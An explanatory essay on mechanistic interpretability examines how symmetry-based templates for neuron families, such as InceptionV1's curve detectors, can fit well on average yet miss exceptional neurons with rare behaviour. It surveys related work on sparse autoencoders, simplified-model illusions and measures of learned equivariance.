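# What explanations based on symmetry miss: exceptional neurons in neural networks

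## What does it mean to explain many neurons with one template?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, usually millions or more. A training process sets these numbers, so researchers have to work out from them how the network recognises a dog or completes a sentence. One shortcut is symmetry. If the parts in a group are near-copies of a single pattern, a researcher can describe the pattern once and derive every part from it. The explanation is much shorter, but it will describe wrongly, or leave out, any part that departs from the pattern.

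### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, also called units. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In many image networks this function is ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with a high activation is said to "fire". A neuron excites a neuron in the next layer, raising its activation, if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

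Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed studying networks neuron by neuron. A feature is a number that the network computes from its input, ideally one that tracks something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It is often the activation of one neuron, but it can also be a weighted combination of several. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The family's template is the one description from which an explanation derives all of its members.

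### The ten curve detectors

The standard example of a family comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers, mixed3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. To check that these neurons are versions of one detector, Olah and colleagues rotated pictures that made one of them fire. As the pictures turned, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

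The weights have the same structure. A curve detector in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons. If the two neurons are tuned to similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, and if they are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole arrangement rotates with the orientation each detector is tuned to.

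Mathematicians call this kind of regularity equivariance. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies the definition to the curve detectors. Let x be a patch of a picture and f(x) the list of the ten activations, (c₁(x), c₂(x), …, c₁₀(x)). On the left-hand side, g then rotates the picture, and on the right-hand side it moves the entries of the list.

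Suppose the detectors are spaced exactly 36 degrees apart, and a curve activates detector 3 strongly and its neighbours weakly, giving the (invented) activations (0, 1, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the picture by 36 degrees moves each number one place along, to (0, 0, 1, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the rotation amounts to relabelling the neurons. If r is the 36-degree turn, then cᵢ₊₁(r·x) = cᵢ(x), with detector 1 following detector 10 because ten turns make a full circle.

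Applying that rule repeatedly, we find that detector i responds to a picture exactly as detector 1 would respond to the same picture turned back by (i − 1) × 36 degrees. Someone who understands c₁ therefore understands all ten. Real detectors are not evenly spaced, so we have to list each one's angle, but we still need only one template and ten angles instead of ten descriptions.

A template shortens the explanation of a circuit even more. If ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 pairs of neurons and, at 25 weights a pair, 2,500 numbers to explain. If the symmetry holds, the weights between two detectors depend, apart from a rotation, only on the angle between them, so ten grids of weights (250 numbers) and an instruction to rotate them describe all 100 pairs. Olah and colleagues demonstrated this pattern on four detectors at right angles to one another, which they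 had picked for their clean weights and even spacing. A square grid fits onto itself only after quarter turns, so weights rotated by 36 degrees can match only approximately.

Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees of rotation, because a line turned that far is the same line. Other families in InceptionV1 repeat a feature in different hues, at different sizes or as mirror images, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

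There is decent evidence that the curve template captures something real about the network and isn't just a convenient grouping. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of curve neurons by hand, using the algorithm they had found in the weights. These artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of curve radii and orientations. As a different check, Olah and colleagues trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They did not try to tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but it developed counterparts to many of InceptionV1's large rotated families, including curve detectors.

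That network was designed to have rotated copies, but InceptionV1 was not. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the picture, and a curve detector in the top left corner is identical to its copy in the bottom right. The ten rotated detectors have no such guarantee. Training produced a separate set of weights for each, and although these sets happen to resemble one another, any of the ten could differ from the rest.

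### The copied function and the warning

Programmers sometimes "inline" a function, which means putting a full copy of its code everywhere it is needed instead of referring to one shared copy. Someone reading such a program without its documentation will meet the same passage repeatedly, but once they notice the repetition, they only need to study the passage carefully once. Olah and colleagues compared equivariance to finding "the same inlined function repeated throughout the code".

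The comparison also shows where the method can fail. If somebody has altered a line in one copy, a reader who recognises the function and skips ahead will miss the change, and readers who know the function well will be more tempted to skip. In the conclusion of the same article, Olah and colleagues warn that "one unit may be wired up slightly differently, or have a small exception", and that treating such a unit as one more copy "could leave gaps in our understanding".

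### Four ways to break a pattern

A family can have no neuron at an angle where the template predicts a detector. Olah and colleagues called these absences "holes", and the curve detectors have some. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which can draw on many neurons. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations that had no neuron.

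So the network did represent those curves, but across several neurons. The "double curve" detector, neuron 359 in mixed3b, may be involved in this kind of sharing. It responds to curves at two very different angles, and Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with stronger pressure to keep few features active, the double-curve feature weakened and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the neuron carries two separate curve signals. Gorton presented these results as early examples, not a systematic survey.

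In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of directions in a layer's activations, rather than the single directions that a sparse autoencoder looks for. One such group stayed active for curves at every orientation. On this account, the ten neurons and Gorton's extra features are all partial views of a single continuous loop, and position along the loop gives the curve's angle. A description of the whole layer may therefore have no gaps, even though a list of neurons does. But it provides even less information about any individual neuron than the template did, which is a drawback for anyone interested in exceptions.

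A second possibility is that one neuron in the group is wired differently. Suppose one of the ten curve detectors also had a strong positive weight from a neuron that detects the border between green and purple. It would behave like the other nine on most photographs, but it would fire more than the template predicts on a green and purple object. A researcher who had derived its description from the other nine would not know why. Olah and colleagues could not have ruled this out from the weights they understood. *Zoom In* describes a "long tail of smaller connections" between the curve detectors and other features, and says that the role of many smaller weights was unknown.

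Two neurons can have different weights and still compute nearly the same result by different routes. A neuron can also differ from its family in behaviour, doing the family's job on most inputs and a second job on rare ones. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, but conceded that these did not fully exclude "some rare secondary case" in which a detector fires for something else. They concluded that any such stimulus must be rare or must produce weaker activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent example from a language model, a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado mode".

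Opinion has shifted on how often neurons have a second, unrelated function. In 2020, researchers saw "polysemantic" neurons as a major obstacle. A well-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence, and that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools explained most of the apparent disorder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that language-model neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. If these results hold up, one short description is roughly right for most neurons. The results are weaker evidence against rare second functions, because Shone and Dunlap's figure counts concepts that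 a neuron contributes at the same moment. A neuron that does one thing in nearly every text and something unrelated in a handful would hardly affect that figure.

Finally, some neurons belong to no family. Gorton discusses neuron 44 in conv2d1, the second layer of InceptionV1, which earlier researchers could not categorise when they sorted the network's early neurons into groups. The sparse autoencoder broke it down into a mixture of features, including detectors for brightness gradients at various angles and for colour contrast. No template makes any prediction about a neuron like this, so none can be wrong about it. An explanation that consists of families leaves it out, and a researcher who checks each family against its own members will never come across it.

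### Why renumbering neurons is a different kind of symmetry

Neural networks have another symmetry that sounds very similar but has almost nothing to do with templates. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping neurons 3 and 7, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and related facts.

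The algebra is short. Take a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing ones, and σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each number separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂P⁻¹. Because σ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, so

W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂P⁻¹Pσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

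The two reorderings cancel whatever the weights are, even if the weights are random or the neurons have nothing in common. For ten neurons, all 3,628,800 orderings leave the function unchanged.

Equivariance is a much stronger condition, which concerns what happens when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. If R is the operation that rotates the input, the curve detectors approximately satisfy σ(W₁Rx) = Pσ(W₁x), where P is the particular reordering that shifts each detector by one place. This requires the neurons' weights to be rotated copies of one another, so random weights would not satisfy it. An exceptional neuron, one that departs from its family's template by more than the family's ordinary scatter, violates this equation, but the renumbering rule would hold even if all ten neurons were exceptional. The fact that a network's neurons can be renumbered is therefore no reason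 to think that one description fits them all.

Even in a good family of neurons, the template fits only approximately. The difference between its predictions and the real weights or activations is called the residual. Much of the residual may be harmless, the kind of small variation that separately learned sets of weights would show anyway. But it also contains any meaningful difference between one neuron and the rest of the family, and even a small difference can have large effects if later layers weight that neuron heavily or if it becomes active in a situation that nobody tested. A template is useful only because it leaves out detail, and whether that detail matters remains an open question.

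## How can a template fit almost perfectly and still miss a neuron that matters?

Researchers usually report a template's fit as one number, such as the share of the weights or activations it accounts for. That number combines errors over many neurons, and often over many inputs. One neuron can therefore fit the template badly and barely change the number, especially if the mismatch affects only rare inputs.

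### Fitting the template

Suppose a family has n detectors, each tuned to a different angle. Let wᵢ be the list of detector i's incoming weights, and let gᵢ be the rotation that takes the template to that detector's angle. To fit the template, we turn every detector's weights back so that they all face the same way, and then take the average:

t = (1/n)(g₁⁻¹w₁ + g₂⁻¹w₂ + … + gₙ⁻¹wₙ).

To predict detector i, we turn the template forward again, which gives gᵢt. The residual is therefore:

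rᵢ = wᵢ − gᵢt.

Each 5×5 grid of weights in a curve detector comes from an earlier curve detector with its own angle. To turn the weights back, we have to rotate each grid and also reassign it to the earlier detector at the matching new angle.

We can measure the size of a list of weights by its squared length, the sum of the squares of its entries. If the transformations preserve squared length, as quarter turns of a grid do, the average is the template that minimizes the total squared length of the residuals.

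*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) uses the same split to train networks. It divides a layer's weights into a part that obeys the symmetry exactly and a remainder at right angles to it, then pushes the network towards symmetry by adding the remainder's squared length to the training loss as a penalty. This penalty is one number for the whole layer, so one large departure from symmetry raises it as much as many small ones whose squares add up to the same total.

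### An invented family of sixteen neurons

The numbers in this example are invented. A family has sixteen neurons, all already turned to face the same way. The template's weights have a squared length of 1. Fifteen of the neurons each have these weights plus noise with a squared length of 0.0025, and the noise averages to zero across the fifteen. The sixteenth neuron has the template's weights plus a weight of 1 from a signal that the others ignore. That signal is 1 in one input in 100,000 and 0 in the rest.

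We fit the template to the fifteen regular neurons. The squared residuals add up to 15 × 0.0025 + 1 = 1.0375, and the squared weights to 15 × 1.0025 + 2 = 17.0375. The residual is therefore about 6.1% of the squared weights, and nearly all of it comes from one neuron. (In practice we wouldn't know which neuron to leave out. If we averaged all sixteen, a sixteenth of the extra weight would leak into the template, which would then predict a weak connection to the signal for every neuron. The residual would fall to 5.7%.)

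What about the neurons' responses? Assume that the other inputs are independent of one another and of the signal, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Before the nonlinearity (the ReLU step), the average square of a neuron's response is

E[(w·x)²] = w₁²E[x₁²] + w₂²E[x₂²] + …

so each squared weight counts in proportion to the average square of its input. This is 1 for an ordinary input but only 0.00001 for the signal. The residual's average squared response is 15 × 0.0025 + 0.00001 = 0.03751, out of a family total of 16.03751, or 0.23%. The exception adds about 0.00006 percentage points. If we deleted the extra weight and measured again, we would get 0.234% both times.

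But when the signal appears, the template's prediction for the sixteenth neuron is wrong by 1, which is as large as the neuron's typical response and twenty times the typical error for a regular neuron.

| Error of the template | A regular neuron | The exceptional neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual weights | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Average squared error over all inputs | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| Average squared error when the signal is present | 0.0025 | 1 |
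| Largest error on any input of length 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

### Why the errors disagree

The weight-based error counts every connection as if it were always in use. In this example it is 6.1%, the same as the average error on inputs where the signal is always present. The average-case error counts each connection according to how much the network uses it on the inputs we happened to choose, and the worst-case error does not depend on frequency.

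Scoring each neuron separately doesn't help if the score is still an average over ordinary inputs. The exceptional neuron's average error is 250 times smaller than a regular neuron's, so a researcher who ranked the sixteen neurons by how badly the template fits them would put it last. If it had the same noise as the others, its error would be 0.00251 instead of 0.0025, a difference nobody would notice. The extra weight would contribute as much average error as the noise in one regular neuron only if it were about 16, which is far larger than anything in the template.

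The size of a residual weight can also mislead, because the weight's effect depends on its input. A residual weight of 0.05 looks like ordinary noise, but if its input occasionally reaches 100, it shifts the neuron's response by 5. A large residual weight has no effect if its input is never active.

The ReLU can erase an error or let it through. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neuron 379, one of the ten detectors. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. A small change in input makes no difference to a neuron that far below zero, but it can switch on a neuron that is close to firing.

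Cammarata and colleagues also had to decide how to weight rare events. Cammarata labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing neuron 379's activations, drawing a fixed number from each range of activation. Pictures that made the neuron fire strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong firing is so rare that it was invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurs, where the neuron hardly looked like a curve detector. The researchers then weighted each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, and curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that made the neuron misfire.

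That weighting is reasonable if we want to know what the neuron mostly does. But it would give almost no weight to a second function that appeared once in 100,000 pictures, unless the activations on those pictures were enormous.

Researchers who study causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model is a fair summary of a detailed one, explicitly choose between these errors. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) measures a summary's error separately for each intervention (each way of setting some variables by hand), then combines the results, for example by taking the largest error or an average. In one of the paper's examples, a summary has zero error because it has collapsed to a single possible value, so it carries no information.

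### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The sixteen neurons are imaginary, but there is experimental evidence that a simplified model can match a real network closely on familiar inputs and then fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The simplifications didn't use symmetry, so the experiment is similar to template fitting but doesn't test it directly.

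The first networks learned to complete sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict which type should close next, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with an attention head, a component that determines which earlier positions the network reads from. The head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier position, called the key. In these networks, each list had 32 numbers.

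Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and found the few directions in which they varied most. They removed everything outside those directions and reran the network. With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time when the test sequences had arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original network remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

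The simplified versions kept track of whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was enough for the easier cases, but lost some of the finer information about depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may represent some features so weakly that they account for little of the variation, even though its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs depends on them. The extra weight in the invented example has the same property.

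A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers made the head read only from the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several positions. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on sequences nested deeper than any in training, where it did slightly better. An idealised model can therefore leave out a network's failures as well as its abilities.

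The next experiment used larger networks, with four layers of four heads each, trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original network got right. Simplifying a few of the heads changed the prediction more often than simplifying the others. When the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages the network wasn't trained on. This head seems to copy earlier text, and an average over all sixteen heads would have made it look much less important.

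But this experiment is only partly bad news for simplification. When the researchers scored heads and tasks separately, the unusual head already stood out on ordinary Java code. They also saw no gap between ordinary Java and more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The experiment also used small networks and simplified them one component at a time.

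### How much does "largely unchanged" cover?

Researchers have since replaced much more of much larger models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced a language model's internal vectors (the lists of numbers it computes for each word) with the output of an equation, and reported that the model's behaviour remained "largely unchanged".

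The equation treats a text as a set of items in positions. In "cats chase dogs", the items are the three words and the positions are subject, verb and object. Each item i gets a vector fᵢ and each position a vector rᵢ (which has nothing to do with the residuals above). The equation multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, an operation written ⊗, adds up the results and applies a fixed linear map:

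W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b.

This is a kind of template, because a single rule gives the vector for any item in any position. McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors, W and b by minimizing the average squared difference from the real vectors. Their main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the vectors for the varying part of each question in all 25 layers and left the vectors for the instructions unchanged. The model then answered using the replacements.

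Accuracy stayed within 2.36% of the original on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues could also edit the equation, for example to move "clever" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model's output usually changed as if the sentence itself had been edited. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 0.903.

"Largely" is an important qualification, however. The arithmetic questions all had the form a × b + c or a + b × c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the other tasks were similarly narrow. The researchers also had to tell the method which positions to look for. And the main score is the share of correct answers, which can stay the same even if the original and altered models fail on different questions. A peculiarity that spoiled one answer in 100,000 would lower accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, less than 1/2,000 of the gap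 in arithmetic. The edits are a harder test, and about one in ten did not have the predicted effect.

McCoy and colleagues ask whether the deviations from their equation are noise or do something useful. One of their experiments suggests that they are noise. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes for the full stop at its end. The network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reconstructed 96% from the equation's vectors, which leave out the deviations, even though it had never seen such vectors in training.

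This is good evidence that the equation captures real structure. It is weaker evidence that the residual is useless, because the test measures only how well a separate network can recover the words of the sentence, and GPT-OSS may use the residual for something else. A simplification can also improve performance without being accurate, as the deeply nested brackets showed. McCoy and colleagues see important reasons to believe that the deviations give networks abilities that a purely symbolic system would lack, such as combining strict rules with fuzzy statistical knowledge.

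### Good scores from random networks

Average scores can fail in a more basic way. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the set of features it learns, by how well it reconstructs the network's activations and how easily its features can be described in words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores would drop if the network had never been trained.

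Researchers trained dictionaries on language models from the Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the weights. For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description based on examples of text that activated the feature. A model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature.

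In the largest model, the description scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The description scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a fresh random vector every time it occurred, so the test could still detect a complete absence of structure. Their likely explanation for the overlap is that language has its own structure, which a random network passes on or even sharpens. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned to do anything with that word.

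A more specific measurement did find that features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not establish that a dictionary has found learned computation, not that dictionaries from trained networks are meaningless.

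In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data in which they knew every true feature. They packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers. Some features were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each type accounted for 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent.

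As with the sixteen neurons, training rewards a lower average error, and a rare feature contributes very little to it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them. The others still recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions, built from the wrong parts, accounted for about 67% of the variance.

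Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with dictionaries whose features had to stay close to random starting directions, using real language models, where nobody knows the true features. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on how easily their features could be described, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

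### When is it right to ignore small deviations?

A good reply to all of this is that models are supposed to leave things out. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out that the natural and social sciences constantly use causal models that are known to omit causally relevant details. They measure how much accuracy a simpler model loses, so that people can decide whether the simplification is worthwhile.

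Neuroscientists also use templates for families of neurons. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) presents a model that predicts the responses of 6,005 neurons in the first area of the cortex to process visual information. The model uses one set of features for all the neurons, repeated at different orientations, and a separate set of weights to predict each neuron's response from those features. An unusual extra connection in one of these neurons would not be a reason to discard the model.

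For a researcher who wants to know how the sixteen neurons detect curves, the extra weight is likewise a distraction. The template answers that question, and giving the exception as much space as the pattern would make the explanation worse. I think this defence is right for most questions scientists ask about networks, but it depends on the inputs and on how serious a mistake would be.

The measured error holds only if the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the test. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where researchers long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with those patterns could not have revealed this response. In the invented family, the error stays at 0.23% only while the signal is rare. If the signal became common, or if somebody who knew about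 it added it to every picture, the error would rise to 6.1% for the whole family and, for the exceptional neuron alone, to half of its average squared response.

A rare error also has to do little harm. In a network that processes ten million pictures a day, the signal would appear about 100 times a day. This is tolerable if the result is a slightly worse photo search, but it may not be if each error causes serious harm, even though the average error is the same in both cases.

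Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy precise in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They look for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance applies to every component the explanation covers, so a close fit on most neurons cannot make up for a poor fit on one. The user also chooses how to measure the error and on which inputs, so an explanation can be faithful "where it matters" and more abstract elsewhere.

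The template for the sixteen neurons fails a tolerance of 0.01 on each neuron's squared residual weights, because the exceptional neuron scores 1. If the same tolerance applies to each neuron's average squared error over ordinary inputs, all sixteen pass, and the exceptional neuron has the smallest error. Testing every neuron therefore catches the exception only if the researcher measures error on the weights, or on inputs that include the signal. To choose those inputs, the researcher would already need some idea of what the exceptional neuron responds to.

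## How exact are the symmetries in trained vision networks?

Researchers have found that symmetry in trained vision networks is widespread but approximate. They compared neurons by eye, drew test pictures, took a derivative, and averaged a network with its own mirror image. Most of these methods give one score for a layer or a whole network, so they are better evidence about the overall pattern than about any one neuron. The sixteen-neuron example also doesn't show how closely real neurons follow their templates.

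### The families in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found InceptionV1's families by looking through its neurons for features that resembled one another. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers. They include the curve detectors and the fifteen neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021), which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Some features repeat after less than a full turn, such as a detector for hatched textures, which looks the same after 90 degrees.

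Other neurons respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and there are versions for many hues. Colour-contrast neurons, which respond to opposite hues on either side of a boundary, vary in both hue and orientation. These two kinds of variation overlap, because moving halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two sides, just as a half turn does. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but the small ones are in early layers and the large ones in later layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common.

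The weights follow the same patterns. Each high-low frequency detector has the same arrangement of incoming weights, rotated to a different angle. Each neuron that responds to a central hue gets excitation from the neuron for the same hue in the previous layer, inhibition from neurons for slightly different hues and almost nothing from neurons for very different ones. These weights depend on the difference between two hues, just as the weights between curve detectors depend on the difference between two angles.

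But Olah and colleagues picked these hue neurons because their circuit was straightforward, as they did with the four curve detectors at right angles. They note that other neurons, such as those that respond to hues from yellow to red, have more complex weights. The examples show that the patterns exist, but not how closely a typical neuron follows one.

Some families don't fit the mathematical definition of equivariance, which requires the transformations to form a group. Roughly, this means that combining any two gives another transformation in the set, and that each can be undone. Rotations by multiples of 36 degrees satisfy this. But InceptionV1 also has detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog head, and pairs that detect the same thing in humans and in dogs. No simple operation on a picture turns a human into a dog. This matters for finding exceptions because,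 in a rotation family, we can use the rotation to predict every weight in the next detector, then subtract that prediction to get the residual. Without such a rule for snout length, we can see that two neurons are similar but can't calculate how far either departs from the template.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated part of the slow work of finding families by eye. Gorton made 32 versions of each picture, using 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and trained a dictionary of features to predict the activations for all 32 from the activations for the original. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. To compare two features, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one as each rotation or flip would and kept the best match. The features in mixed3b fell into clusters that largely agreed with the families researchers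 had already proposed, which makes those families less dependent on a researcher's eye. However, a feature needs only a good overall match to join a cluster, so one with a small exception would probably still join.

### Tests on the curve detectors

Researchers have tested the ten curve detectors most thoroughly. When they rotated photographs, each detector's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle. The bumps left two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller gaps on the opposite side. The double-curve detectors partly fill these gaps.

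The researchers then drew artificial curves, which let them vary the angle and radius separately. Some drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in brightness and colour made little difference. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded sharp angles into curves.

These results support the template, but changes in a drawing's angle or radius that a person could barely notice sometimes shifted a detector's activation by several standard deviations. A template with a smooth bump for each detector doesn't predict these irregularities. If they differ from one detector to the next, a list of ten angles can't describe them either.

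Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds to curves at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Testing it with artificial curves revealed the extra responses because they were also to curves. The same test would have missed an extra response to, say, a particular kind of fur.

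### Building the family by hand, or by force

The hand-built detectors in *Curve Circuits* test the template in a different way. One researcher wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without looking at the original weights. The artificial detectors responded to drawings of curves much as the natural ones did, but variations in colour and texture, which the natural detectors mostly ignore, disrupted their responses. The template was good enough to detect curves, but it presumably left out connections that make the natural detectors more reliable. These connections may be much the same in all ten detectors, in which case they are not exceptions and belong in a better template.

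The network that Olah and colleagues trained with built-in rotated copies also tests the template. Besides curve detectors, it developed counterparts to InceptionV1's detectors for object boundaries, sharp, protruding curves, and fur that parts in a particular direction. They regard this as a successful prediction, and I think they are right, because the design did not specify what the rotated features should detect.

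Because the network's training wasn't tuned, the experiment can't show how much of its very poor accuracy comes from exact symmetry and how much from careless training, so the result doesn't establish that InceptionV1 needs its exceptions.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested mirror symmetry by training about twenty copies each of several versions of VGG11, a convolutional network, on small photographs in ten categories. The ordinary version averaged 90.1% accuracy. A version whose features had to come in exact mirrored pairs, with half as many weights to learn, averaged 89.9%. That difference is no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so enforcing exact mirror symmetry had almost no effect on average accuracy. These averages don't show whether the ordinary networks had exceptions that mattered on a few rare pictures.

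### Measuring symmetry with a derivative

Looking at neurons one by one is impractical for hundreds of networks. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed an automatic measure and applied it to 410 image classifiers. We rotate a picture by a tiny angle t, run the network, undo the rotation in the output and see how fast the result changes as t grows from zero:

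Lf(x) = lim (as t → 0) of [gₜ⁻¹·f(gₜ·x) − f(x)] / t.

This is called a Lie derivative. It contains one number for each output of the network, and if the network is exactly equivariant, they are all zero. (The output of a classifier is a list of category scores, which has no direction to rotate back, so the scores should simply stay the same.) Gruver and colleagues then square these numbers, add them up, divide by the number of outputs and average over many pictures:

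error = E[‖Lf(x)‖²] / (number of outputs).

The derivative can also be split between layers. If layer h feeds layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

where df describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the error that f introduces, and the second is the error from h after f has amplified or reduced it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a contribution for every layer.

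More accurate classifiers tended to have smaller equivariance errors for shifts, shears and rotations. Convolutional networks have shift symmetry built in, but they were no more equivariant than vision transformers of the same accuracy, which don't. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than an architectural change intended to reduce it. Learned symmetry can be nearly as good as built-in symmetry. A large transformer fine-tuned on rotated handwritten digits misread 1.14% of them, compared with 0.68% for the best specially designed network.

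Much of the remaining error comes from aliasing, the effect that makes a striped shirt shimmer on television. When a grid is too coarse for a fine pattern, a false coarse pattern appears that moves by the wrong amount when the picture moves. Layers that shrink the picture cause aliasing, and so does ReLU, because it creates fine detail that the grid can't represent. Even a network whose neurons had perfectly matching weights would have some error, so a high error score for a layer doesn't imply that the layer contains an exceptional neuron.

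A low score doesn't rule out an exceptional neuron either, because one bad output among 1,000 barely changes the average. The score also depends on which pictures are used. Gruver and colleagues used 100 test photographs for their analysis of layers, too few to catch a response that occurs once in 100,000 photographs. They also found that networks were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less equivariant on medical images of tissue and retinas.

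For rotations, it would be misleading to look at each neuron's number separately instead of adding them up. Gruver and colleagues' sample code turns each neuron's map of activations back to its original position, but doesn't transfer activity from one neuron to another. If a curve turns by one degree, one curve detector fires slightly less and its neighbour slightly more, and the calculation would count both changes as errors even though the template predicts them. To avoid this, we would have to specify which neuron should take over from which, which requires already knowing the family.

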